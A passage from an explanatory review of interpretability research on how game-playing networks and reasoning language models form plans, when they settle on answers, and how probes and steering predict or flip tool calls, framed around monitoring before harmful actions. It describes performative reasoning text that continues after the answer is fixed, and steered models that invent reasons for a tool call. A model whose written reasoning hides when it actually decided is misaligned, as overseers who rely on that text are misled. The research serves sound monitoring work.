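The network also gains time to plan by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, although each step lowers its score by 0.1 points. Most of these circles begin within the first five steps of a level. Taufeeque and colleagues found that giving the network six thinking steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. When they replaced individual circles with the same number of thinking steps, the network's next 30 moves stayed the same in at least 60 per cent of levels.

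While the agent circled, the decoded plan grew by 2.03 squares per step, compared with 1.37 at similar moments in other levels. A few of the circles may be accidents, but most seem to delay an irreversible push until the plan is ready. To someone who saw only the moves, the circling would look like a fault. It is also a good time to intervene, because the plan is still changing and no box has moved.

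### How a route grows and disappears

Probes had shown that the network contains a plan, but not how it builds one. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of this in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* by inspecting the network's channels one by one. Each of the three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board, and a channel is one of those numbers across all the squares. Most of the 96 channels have a plain meaning. For example, one channel is active on the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right.

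The researchers classed 59 of the 96 channels as path channels, which store the routes of boxes and of the agent. When they erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps, the network's success rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, since erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered the success rate by 41.3 per cent.

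Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. The long-term channel stores the second push until the first has happened, and then the second push moves to the short-term channel.

The network extends routes using what the paper calls plan extension kernels, which are small tables of weights that a layer applies in the same way at every square. If a square is marked "push right", one kernel also marks the next square to the right, while another extends the route backward from a target. Other kernels let a route turn a corner, but their weights are smaller, so routes tend to run straight until something stops them.

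The invented level below shows the process in simplified form. `@` is the agent, `B` is the box, `T` is the target and `#` is a wall. Each arrow marks a square from which the network plans to push the box and points in the direction of the push.

```
1 start      2 growing    3 blocked    4 joined
########     ########     ########     ########
#..#####     #..#####     #..#####     #..#####
#@B..###     #@>>.###     #@>>x###     #@v..###
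#..#####     #..#####     #..#####     #.v#####
#.....T#     #...>>T#     #..>>>T#     #.>>>>T#
########     ########     ########     ########
```

In the second picture, one route grows right from the box and another grows back from the target. In the third, the route from the box reaches a wall at the square marked `x`. Walls produce negative values in the path channels, and the kernels that lengthened the route now carry the negative value back along it. The arrows fade until "push right" is weak at the box and the competing move, "push down", replaces it. The new route down from the box then meets the one coming from the target.

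The takeover depends on another set of weights, through which the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square, so a slightly stronger direction soon suppresses the rest. When the researchers removed the weights between two directions in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

The researchers also tested whether negative values cause the network to drop routes. In a larger level, they made the negative values at a wall positive, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. They then made the same change in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan was fading next to a negative value. This stopped the fading in 85 per cent of cases in the long-term channels and 49 per cent in the short-term channels, where negative values also have other uses.

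An accurate reading of the network's plan at the second picture would show an agent about to ruin the level, because a box in that upper passage can never come out. Two pictures later, the network has corrected the plan, so an alarm at the second picture would have blocked a harmless run. Waiting is also risky, because the agent may move before the network corrects its plan.

Researchers disagree about whether this process counts as search. The 2024 study concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value, because the researchers could find no representation of a plan's value. The 2025 paper argues that the strength of a path channel works somewhat like a value, but one of its experiments shows that the resemblance is rough. The researchers gave the network two half-built routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two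 squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short, it chose the shorter one. Normally a short route wins because it is finished first. The strength of the path channels doesn't reflect a route's length, although the researchers think the network probably counts the active squares when it estimates its future reward. Still, routes compete and impossible ones disappear, so the process is more like search than preparing a rhyme at a line break is.

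Understanding the mechanism also let the researchers repair it. On boards much larger than the 10 by 10 grids used in training, routes fade out after 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 stopped the fading, and the network then solved a 40 by 40 level it had failed before. Four other networks, trained separately, developed the same kinds of channels and kernels.

Editing path channels directly also worked better than editing along a probe's direction, raising the success rate for the agent's own movements from 21 to 53 per cent. The probes had given weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. The remaining failures happened because the agent-movement channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was.

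### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, at the time the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. Leela normally combines its network with a search program, but they examined only the network that proposes moves, without the search. This network processes a position once and gives each legal move a probability. It has 15 layers with attention, much like a language model, and treats each of the 64 squares as a token.

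"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests the network Leela Chess Zero on about 22,500 puzzles, each with a single winning line, that Leela solves and a weaker network doesn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate. If Leela looks ahead to the rook's move, its activations at h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move.

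The researchers altered each position slightly, for example by removing a piece, and patched activations from the altered position into the original run, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the odds of the correct first move, on average, by the equivalent of a fall in probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50 to about 37 per cent.

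They also found an attention head that carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number in this head to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50 to 18 per cent in the probability the network gave the correct move. A probe identified the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent when applied to a network with random weights.

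Jenner and colleagues chose hard puzzles that the network gets right and followed only one line of play in each. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested for later moves and found traces of the fifth and seventh, though the seventh was barely decodable. Cruz also examined puzzles with two lines that were about equally good. Disturbing the square of a later move in one line often made the network favour the other, which suggests that it had considered both. Cruz says the experiments can't settle whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

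Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) later showed in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that a network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. They adapted the logit lens to Leela to see which move each layer would choose, and found 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which a middle layer had the winning move but the final output was a different one. The signs of look-ahead remained in these puzzles. Probes decoded the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in the solved puzzles, and blocking the attention head that Jenner and colleagues had identified still made the right move less likely.

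Most of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent of cases the network played a quiet move instead. Its late layers give more weight to safe positions than its early ones do. Sandmann and colleagues steered the network at layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 more but fail 129 it had solved before. The preference for safe positions therefore helps in some cases, but it seems to be a main cause of the forgetting.

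In 63 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last attention step, and only the final arithmetic step displaced it. Someone reading Leela's plan just before that step would have predicted a sacrifice that Leela did not play. The representation of the plan was accurate and had a causal effect on the output, but something else overrode it. A monitor should therefore also compare the plan it reads with the action the network finally proposes.

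### Why these networks are easier to read

Researchers know where to look for a plan in a game-playing network because parts of the network correspond to squares on the board. In a chess network, information about the square h4 tends to be in the part for h4. In a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the plan for a box is in the parts for the squares the box will cross. Language models have no such layout to show where a plan will be. Depending on the model, the plan for a rhyme may be at the line break or may stay at the last word of the first line.

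Games also limit what a plan can contain. A Sokoban probe has five possible answers for each square, and the finished game shows which was correct. An agent that runs commands can do the same thing with many differently worded commands, so someone must first decide which ones count as the same plan. Experiments on language models that move through grids have part of this advantage. Chess also makes controlled comparisons easy, because removing one piece can change the best move while leaving almost everything else unchanged.

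The DRC is also tiny, with 1.29 million parameters, and it stores its plan in the same channels throughout a level. Even so, Taufeeque and colleagues found no clear meaning for 21 of its 96 channels. They can't explain how it decides to leave one box and work on another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the whole plan. Leela's network has 109 million parameters, and Jenner and colleagues say they don't have a good understanding of the exact algorithms it has learned.

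## When a reasoning model settles on its answer

When a language model reasons in text, researchers can use forced answering to find out when it settled on its answer, without knowing where in the network to look. They have mostly done this with exam questions in mathematics, logic and science, which have short answers that a program can compare.

*Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025) and *Settle* (2026) both place the commitment point where the forced answer last changes. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) instead places it at the sentence that raises the model's confidence most.

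### The largest jump in confidence

Their method has five steps:

1. Let the model reason to the end, and split the reasoning into n sentences.
2. For each i from 0 to n, keep only the first i sentences, close the reasoning and add "Therefore, the final answer is". At i = 0 the model has no reasoning to use, and at i = n it has all of it.
3. Record the model's answer and its confidence, p_i.
4. Work out how much each sentence raised the confidence: Δ_i = p_i − p_(i−1).
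5. Place the "commitment boundary" at the sentence with the largest Δ_i.

In the invented example below, the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5.

| i | Last sentence kept | Forced answer | p_i | Δ_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (no reasoning) | 53 | 0.20 | |
| 1 | There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5. | 53 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | Six numbers are multiples of both, so I must subtract 6. | 47 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
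| 3 | But wait, should 100 count? | 47 | 0.93 | −0.01 |
| 4 | Yes, it is the twentieth multiple of 5. | 47 | 0.96 | 0.03 |

The boundary is at the second sentence. The last two sentences read like checking, but the answer would have been the same without them.

The researchers also sort the sentences into stages, using a threshold halfway between p_0 and p_n. The threshold is 0.58 here. If the confidence is at or below the threshold, the model has no guess yet. If it is above the threshold, the model has a "mid-guess" when its forced answer differs from the final one and a "final guess" when the two match.

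They applied the method to three open models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B). The questions were competition mathematics from MATH-500 and AIME 2025, logic puzzles from ZebraLogic, and graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond.

The paper defines p_i inconsistently. In the main text, it is the model's confidence in whichever answer it currently favours, while in an appendix it is the probability of the first token of the final answer. The choice of definition can move the boundary. If the model in the example had been 0.62 confident in 53, a wrong answer, after the first sentence, the largest jump would be there under the main text's definition. In gpt-oss-20b, nearly all the forced answers after the boundary matched the final one, so the inconsistency probably affected few of that model's traces.

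A more important limit is the choice of traces. Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace in which the model already answered correctly without reasoning, or in which reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. They also dropped traces in which a different answer began with the same token as the final one, as can happen with 420 and 49. This affected about 9 per cent of traces on average, but 57 per cent of gemma-4-26B's traces on AIME 2025.

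These filters guarantee that confidence rises a good deal somewhere in each remaining trace. The rule picks the largest jump, so it returns a boundary for any trace, even one in which confidence climbs gently from start to finish. Finding a boundary therefore proves little unless its jump is much larger than the others. The filters also remove questions that the model finds easy and most cases in which it reasons its way to a wrong answer. A safety team would particularly want to know about the wrong answers.

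Across 3,119 gpt-oss-20b traces on MATH-500, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Scalena and colleagues report this ratio only for that model and benchmark, and a study of a grid-world agent, discussed later, disputes how sharp commitment is.

The boundary's position varied more between models than between tasks. In gemma-4-26B it came after 13 to 23 per cent of the reasoning, depending on the benchmark, and in gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 per cent. After the boundary, confidence stayed above the halfway threshold in every trace.

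The reasoning before the boundary seems to matter. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b often made one or more confident mid-guesses before its final answer, and the traces with mid-guesses were more than twice as long as the others (688 tokens against 306). Different attempts at the same question tended to pass through the same mid-guesses. A reviewer who stopped the model at a mid-guess would get a confident answer that the model was about to abandon.

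### Text that continues after the answer

After the boundary, the models keep writing as if the question were still open. Scalena and colleagues counted sentences that begin with words such as "wait", "but" and "check", and found them about equally common before and after the boundary. For Qwen3-14B, roughly 12 per cent of sentences begin with "but" in both parts. The researchers call the later text epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

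To test this, they took gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME 2025 and changed some of the numbers by up to 5 in either direction. The model still gave its original answer 61 per cent of the time when they corrupted 20 per cent of the numbers before the boundary, and 95 per cent of the time when they corrupted 20 per cent of the numbers after it. When they corrupted half of the numbers, it kept its answer 27 per cent of the time for changes before the boundary and 72 per cent for changes after it.

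The comparison isn't quite fair, because the two conditions differ in more than where the errors were. When the errors came before the boundary, the researchers also deleted everything after it, so the model had no later text to help it recover. When the errors came after the boundary, the model still had all of the earlier reasoning intact, which may have included a plain statement of the answer.

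Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, shows how much a stated answer can affect a model's accuracy. He gave Qwen 2.5-3B worked solutions to school mathematics problems and corrupted the last third of each. Accuracy fell by 76 percentage points when the solutions ended with a line stating the answer, but by only 4 points when he removed that line first. In another test, he left the working correct and changed only the stated answer. Models with about 7 billion parameters got almost every question wrong, while a 32-billion-parameter model followed the wrong line only about 1 per cent of the time.

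Corrupting numbers before the boundary may therefore have changed answers partly by altering a number that gpt-oss-20b would otherwise have copied. The test still supports the claim that the later text is seldom needed, but it is weaker evidence that the earlier text contains all the working. When the researchers corrupted half of the later numbers, 28 per cent of the answers changed, so later text can affect the answer if it contains enough errors.

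Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, found similar continuations with a different method. They used the logit lens to see when the correct answer reached a probability of 0.3, and compared this with whether the answer had appeared in the text yet. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, the two measures agreed at 61.9 per cent of steps. Agreement depended heavily on the task. It was 91 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B on one set of logic problems and 4 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B on a set of planning problems.

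Li and colleagues found that 58 per cent of the mismatches they detected were steps at which the probability of the answer hardly changed. They interpret these steps as text written after the model had settled on its answer. Replacing the text of such steps left accuracy almost unchanged. Their measure is rough because a text can mention the right answer long before it reaches a conclusion. They also track the correct answer, which may not be the one the model prefers.

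Garcia found that the models in his study committed to an answer early in fewer than 5 per cent of cases when they were writing their own reasoning.

### Finding the boundary while the model is still reasoning

Truncation is a way to study finished traces. To use it live, a monitor would have to stop after every sentence and run the model again to get an answer, which would take a lot of compute for long reasoning. A monitor could also identify the largest jump only in hindsight, as with any commitment point. The threshold for a final guess also depends on p_n, the confidence at the end.

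A probe avoids the extra runs because it uses activations that the model has already computed. Scalena and colleagues used truncation to label each sentence as no guess, mid-guess or final guess, then trained probes to predict the label from only that sentence and a limited stretch of earlier ones. They trained the probes on half of the MATH-500 traces and tested them on other MATH-500 questions and on the three benchmarks not used in training. The table gives the results in per cent, with a range for the three new benchmarks. The delay is the median distance from the boundary to the point where the probe fired, as a share of the reasoning.

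| Model | Questions | Detected | Fired early | Missed | Exact sentence | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | MATH-500 | 92 | 6 | 0 | 27 | 9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | New benchmarks | 69–97 | 3–20 | 0 | 20–23 | 3–23 |
| gemma-4-26B | MATH-500 | 62 | 16 | 25 | 15 | 30 |
| gemma-4-26B | New benchmarks | 98–99 | 0 | 1–2 | 0–7 | 25–36 |
| Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 | 98 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| Qwen3-14B | New benchmarks | 78–98 | 0–21 | 0–2 | 4–25 | 5–47 |

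The detection rates look better than they are. The paper defines a detection as firing within two sentences of the boundary, but this seems inconsistent with gemma-4-26B's results on the new benchmarks, where the probe detected 98 per cent of boundaries with a delay of at least a quarter of the reasoning. The rates for detection, early firing and misses also add up to about 100 per cent in most rows, so "detected" probably covers any firing that was not early, however late it came. Gemma-4-26B's low score on MATH-500 is also puzzling, because an appendix gives a detection rate of 95 per cent for the best probe on that model and benchmark.

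More impressively, a probe trained only on mathematics can usually detect that a model has settled on its answer to a logic puzzle or a chemistry question, though it is much worse at identifying the sentence where this happened. On the worst of the new benchmarks, it also fired too early, while the answer could still have changed, in about a fifth of the traces from gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-14B.

Scalena and colleagues then used the probes to stop the reasoning early. On MATH-500, stopping gpt-oss-20b at the first sentence labelled as a final guess kept 89 per cent of its full accuracy and saved 39 per cent of the tokens. Waiting for five such sentences in a row kept 98 per cent of the accuracy and saved 26 per cent of the tokens. On the logic puzzles, stopping early lowered accuracy from 97 to 86 per cent and saved only 6 per cent of the tokens.

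The saving also measures warning time, since it is the share of the reasoning left when the probe fires. A monitor that had to interrupt gpt-oss-20b would have had plenty of time on a typical mathematics problem but very little on a logic puzzle.

Another approach is to train the model to stop by itself. *Settle* uses forced answers to find where an answer became stable in recorded traces, then trains the model's decision to stop. On MATH-500, Qwen3-4B trained this way scored about 6 percentage points higher than the same model trained only on shortened traces, while using almost the same number of tokens. A model that stopped soon after settling would write less text after that point that could mislead a reader.

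### Easy questions and hard ones

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, asked how much earlier the answer can be read from a model's activations than from its text. They studied two large open models, DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B. At many points in each trace, they tried to predict the model's eventual choice among four options in three ways:

- A probe read the activations up to that point.
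- Forced answering made the model choose at once.
- A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning so far and named the option the model seemed to be heading for, or replied "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign.

On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe and forced answering were already accurate when the reasoning began, while the text monitor could identify the answer only later. On GPQA-Diamond, which usually requires several steps of reasoning, the probe and forced answering were much less accurate at the start, and all three methods improved gradually.

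The researchers measured this contrast by comparing how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the two rates was 0.417 on the easy questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. For GPT-OSS, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, so its text tracked its answers less closely on hard questions than DeepSeek-R1's did. The probes were trained only on MMLU, which could have made them less accurate on GPQA-Diamond, but forced answering needs no training and gave the same contrast.

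Two of DeepSeek-R1's traces show the difference. Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence in the final answer was above 90 per cent before the first sentence and stayed there throughout. Asked about printing part of a tuple in Python 3, the model first favoured an answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 it identified the difference between the versions, and the text and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

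Boppana and colleagues call reasoning of the first kind performative. They attribute it to training, though the word may suggest an intention to deceive. Developers train these models mainly to reach correct answers, which does little to encourage them to keep their reasoning short or indicate that they are already sure.

They conclude that performative reasoning depends on difficulty, whereas Scalena and colleagues found that the model mattered more than the task. The filters may explain part of the disagreement, because Scalena and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer correctly without reasoning, where one would expect the text to lag furthest behind. Their boundary still came well before the end, so unnecessary later text isn't confined to easy recall.

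### Why the probe had to read many tokens

An ordinary probe, which reads the activations at one token, failed at this task. On MMLU-Redux it identified DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer 31.85 per cent of the time, when chance was about 28 per cent. An attention probe reached 87.98 per cent at the same layer. It gives every token so far a weight, and then combines the activations according to those weights. In simplified form, if **h**_j is the activation at token j, the probe computes

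a_j = exp(**q** · **h**_j) / Σ_k exp(**q** · **h**_k), and then **c** = Σ_j a_j **h**_j.

The probe predicts the answer from **c**. During training, it learns the vector **q**, which determines the tokens it draws on, and the weights that turn **c** into a choice between A, B, C and D.

The gap probably exists because the model doesn't repeat its answer in the activations at every token. When it writes "the" in a sentence about option C, the activations at that token may contain little beyond what it needs for the next few words, but a token 200 words earlier may contain the answer. As a control, the researchers trained an attention probe on random labels. It scored 28.24 per cent, so the probe's added complexity doesn't make it find answers where there are none.

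A probe may accurately decode an option from a model's activations without detecting the model's final answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that just before a model writes an option's name, its activations must contain that name, whether or not the option is its final answer. They gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several named candidates and probed its activations at the token before it first mentioned a wrong one. In 97 per cent of cases, one probe identified the candidate the model was about to mention. Another, trained to identify the final answer from the same activations, was right 22 per cent of the time, against 19 per cent by chance.

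An exploratory test replaced the activations just before one candidate's name with those from just before another candidate's name. The model then wrote the other name 70 per cent of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0.3 per cent without the replacement. A monitor that treated the name the model was about to write as its decision would often have been wrong.

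Han and colleagues obtained the opposite result with Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions, using an attention probe over all the preceding reasoning. The probe predicted the model's final answer much better than the next option the model would mention. Even before the model had mentioned any option, the probe's accuracy on the final answer was 40 percentage points above the baseline. On questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's own answer 80 per cent of the time and the correct one 12 per cent, so it was not simply solving the question.

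This supports Boppana and colleagues' finding that answers to such questions can be read early. An earlier attempt with a 7-billion-parameter model found almost no early signal, but its probe processed only 64 tokens at a time. The puzzle and MMLU results come from different models, tasks and probes, so nobody yet knows which difference reverses the result. Neither result shows when the model became committed to its answer.

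### What a reader of the text can tell

Someone who sees only the text can't reliably tell whether a model is still deciding or has finished, and hedging words help only a little. Boppana and colleagues had a model mark the places where the reasoning changed direction. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.020 of these changes per step in traces where the probe was at least 90 per cent confident throughout, and 0.045 in the rest. A change of direction is therefore some evidence that the model was uncertain about the question. But the researchers found no consistent link between the timing of these changes and shifts in the probe's confidence, so a "wait" in the text doesn't show that the answer is changing at that moment.

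The gap between the probe and the text monitor also overstates how little a human reader would know. Boppana and colleagues told the monitor not to solve the question itself and to reply "N/A" rather than guess too early. A reader who knows some history could often predict the model's answer to an easy question from the question alone. The monitor measures how clearly the text reveals a choice, so it is a better guide to unfamiliar cases, where the reader can't work out what the model will do without the text.

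Written reasoning is more useful to readers on hard questions, at least for DeepSeek-R1, because the model needs the written steps to reach its answer and a reader can follow them. If the same were true of agents, the text would be more informative when a harmful action required substantial reasoning than when the model was disposed to take it from the start.

### Is a settled answer like a settled plan?

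Scalena and colleagues did not test tasks in which a model uses tools or acts over many steps, so their findings may not apply directly to agents. They say a commitment boundary may not exist in such tasks, or may take a different form.

One reason for doubt is that a correct answer tends to stay the same whether or not the model is committed to it. Once a model has found that 47 numbers are divisible by 3 or 5, checking the sum again gives 47. The forced answer then looks settled even if the model would readily change it on finding an error. Truncation doesn't distinguish what Bratman calls inertia from repeated agreement with the facts. A decision to delete a folder depends on how much risk is acceptable and on what the user would want, so it has no correct value that checking would reproduce in the same way.

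Forcing an answer also distorts a model's behavior less in an exam, where it has to pick one eventually, than in an agent's task. The disk agent from the opening example could measure more folders, look for a backup or ask the developer. A prompt that makes it choose between deleting and compressing rules out these options, which a careful agent would prefer at that stage.

The little direct evidence on actions here suggests that models commit to them later. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies a model that reasons about whether to act or abstain. Until three quarters of the way through the reasoning, a probe's AUROC for predicting the decision stayed between 0.64 and 0.68, about the same as that of a classifier that saw only text. At the end of the reasoning, it was 0.976. By then the activations may have reflected the explanation the model had just written, so the jump doesn't show exactly when the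 model decided. Still, the decision was harder to predict early on than the answers to recall questions, which were readable from the start. Esakkiraja and colleagues could also predict tool calls before any reasoning, so actions may not all follow the same pattern.

An agent also receives new information between its decisions. The disk agent may settle early on which folder is largest, as it would on an exam answer, without having decided to delete it. If its next command reports that the folder has no backup, the agent has a reason to change its plan, and an exam question doesn't test whether it would.

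## Predicting tool calls and unsafe replies before the reasoning ends

Whether to call a tool is one of the simplest choices an agent makes. It has two outcomes, and a program can determine from the text which one occurred. Esakkiraja and colleagues used this choice to study whether reasoning models decide before they reason, testing Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks.

When2Call gives the model a request and a list of tools, which may be empty. A tool call is the right response in about 57 per cent of the examples. In the rest, the model should answer directly, ask for missing information or explain that the tools can't help. The second benchmark combines two parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), one with simple requests that an available tool can fulfil and one with requests that none of the tools fits.

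The researchers trained the probes on what the model did, whether or not it was correct. They placed the probes at nine positions, from just before the first reasoning token to the first token after the reasoning.

Before any reasoning, the AUROC was above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.9 in the fourth. It dropped about 5 per cent of the way through the reasoning, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The earliest probe and the probe at the end of the reasoning gave the same prediction more than 80 per cent of the time. Two probes that each predicted a call at random in 57 per cent of runs would agree about half the time. In the runs where the probes disagreed, the reasoning may have changed the outcome, or the early probe may have been wrong.

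Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the dip reflects uncertainty introduced by thinking. The probe's position might also contribute. Just before the reasoning, a probe always reads the same formatting token, but 5 per cent of the way in, it reads whatever word is there. Boppana and colleagues had little success with single-token probes at such points. However, the AUROC recovered at later, equally arbitrary words, so position is unlikely to explain the whole dip. Forcing the model to answer at that point would show whether its preference had really wavered.

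### Pushing a model into a call

The researchers steered the models towards or away from a tool call to test for a causal effect. The table gives the percentage of 100 new examples in which the strongest steering reversed the model's action.

| Model | Benchmark | Call suppressed | Call induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11 | 21 |
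| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58 | 79 |

The push was larger for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, where the activations were also larger. Another table in the paper gives a different value, 45, for the first figure. The control direction from the true-or-false task reversed no actions on either benchmark.

The experiment is weaker evidence about when the model decides. Esakkiraja and colleagues calculated the direction from activations just before the reasoning, but they applied it both while the model processed the prompt and while it generated text, so it could have changed the action at any stage. A better test of an early decision would apply the direction only once, just before the reasoning.

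In the paper's main example, a user types "play baby Shark" and the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B reasons that the tool can't play songs and tells the user so. When steered towards a tool call, it identifies the same mismatch but then reasons that the user may have meant the volume tool, and sets the volume to 100. Someone reading this reasoning would see a silly misunderstanding, with no sign that the researchers had altered the activations.

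Two other language models judged how steering had changed the reasoning. On When2Call, they agreed about 58 of the calls that steering had induced in Qwen3-4B. They judged that in 53 of these, the reasoning contained invented facts, default values or user wishes that supported the call. In the other 5, it mentioned an obstacle but dismissed it. The judges were told which response was steered and in which direction, which may have made them more likely to find rationalisation.

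When steering suppressed a tool call, the reasoning was more often long and hesitant. Asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, Qwen3-4B normally searched for one. Under steering, it questioned whether the city name needed a state, wrote almost three times as much reasoning, and asked the user for more details.

Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that the reasoning often justifies a choice that steering has already imposed. But the altered reasoning may also have helped produce the choice, since the model's action depends on the text it has already generated. Qwen3-4B was easier to steer when it reasoned. With reasoning switched off, the strongest steering on When2Call suppressed 18 per cent of calls and induced 29 per cent.

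The examples that flipped had longer reasoning before steering, on average, than the examples that resisted. This held in all eight combinations of model, benchmark and direction, though the difference was tiny in one. When steering induced calls in Qwen3-4B on When2Call, the examples that flipped averaged 420 tokens and those that resisted averaged 158. Steering probably worked best on close decisions, where the model already had reasons on both sides.

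### A decision, or a property of the prompt?

A probe could predict tool calls very well without detecting a decision. In the BFCL test, the model should call a tool only when one fits the request, and a competent model usually gets this right. A probe that detected only whether a suitable tool existed would therefore predict most of the model's actions. Comparing the probe with a classifier that reads only the prompt's text would show how much the activations add, but the main results don't include such a classifier.

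Researchers can design experiments to remove some cues. For yes-or-no questions, *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) randomly assigns the answers to options A and B, so that a probe must learn the answer rather than the letter. How well a tool fits the task is a harder cue to remove, because a model should base its choice of tool on that fit.

Activations before the first generated token depend only on the prompt, which also limits what any probe can read at this stage. Suppose the software picks tokens with some randomness and the model calls a tool in six out of ten runs on the same prompt. The early activations are the same in all ten runs, so a probe can't tell which runs will include the call. At best, it can estimate how likely a call is. The more important question is whether the activations already contain a preference for an action, or only an assessment of the request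 that the model will use when it reasons.

Steering doesn't resolve this question, because adding a direction that represented "a suitable tool exists" would also lead to more calls. The model would probably reason much as Qwen3-4B did about the song, treating the volume control as the right tool. The control experiment with the true-or-false direction can't rule this out.

A better experiment would separate whether a suitable tool is available from whether the model calls it. The disk agent could have a working delete command while the developer asks it only to list what it would remove. Other prompts could offer no suitable tool but encourage the model to call one anyway. Researchers would train a probe on ordinary cases and test it on these. A probe that detected suitability would predict the wrong action in both kinds of prompt, while one that detected the model's preference would still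 be right.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues ran a test close to this one in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026). They gave four Qwen and Llama models arithmetic problems with a calculator and factual questions with a search tool. A relevant tool was always available, so a probe couldn't predict calls by detecting whether there was one. They counted a tool as necessary if the model got a question wrong at least once in ten attempts without it.

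The models called a tool they didn't need, or failed to call one they needed, in 26.5 to 54 per cent of the arithmetic problems, depending on the model, and in 31 to 42 per cent of the factual questions. Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether a model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. The two probes' weights were almost at right angles in the late layers at the last token of the prompt, just before the model began a tool call or an answer.

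This suggests that the call probe detected more than whether a tool was needed. The evidence isn't conclusive, because two probes can have very different weights and still use related information, and the call probe could have used some other feature of the question.

Cheng and colleagues describe a "knowing-doing gap" because the need probe was usually right when the model acted wrongly. "Knowing" is a strong word for what a probe can decode. Longer sums tend to be harder, so the probe's predictions of need may have depended partly on the length of the sum. The probe was less accurate on factual questions, where the wording gives little clue to the difficulty.

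The need probe was still useful. When the researchers used it to force or block calls, Qwen3-8B's mismatches on arithmetic fell from 41.6 to 9.4 per cent. Blocking every call would have reduced them to about 14.5 per cent without a probe, because only about that share of the problems required the calculator. Llama-3.1-8B's mismatches fell from 37.8 to 14.8 per cent, a more impressive result because neither blocking nor forcing every call would have come close to it. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) proposes a gentler intervention, in which a probe estimates need and the software then starts the model's reply with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question."

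In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) changed one verb in a prompt while keeping the task and tools fixed. Qwen3-8B often called a tool when asked to "write" a function, but could reply in text when asked to "discuss" it. They kept 500 pairs of prompts in which the verb changed whether the model called a tool. In the early layers, patching the activations at the verb could restore the call. In later layers, the effect moved to the last token of the prompt, much as rhyme information moves to the line break in Gemma-3-27B. Patching that last token at layer 24 produced a call in every "discuss" prompt.

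The researchers calculated the average difference between the two kinds of prompt from coding tasks, but it also worked as a steering direction for web search, database queries and email. They then tested it in long conversations from a telecoms benchmark, with 16 to 43 tools. Removing the direction stopped 37 per cent of the calls the model would have made, and adding it produced a call in 70 per cent of the turns where the model would have replied in text. A random direction of the same size changed at most 1.5 per cent.

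This is good evidence of something close to a decision, because the action changed while the tools stayed the same. The decision still came from an assessment of the prompt. Gong and colleagues found that the formatting instructions made the model more likely to call a tool, and that verbs such as "discuss" counteracted this by activating features representing that a tool was unnecessary.

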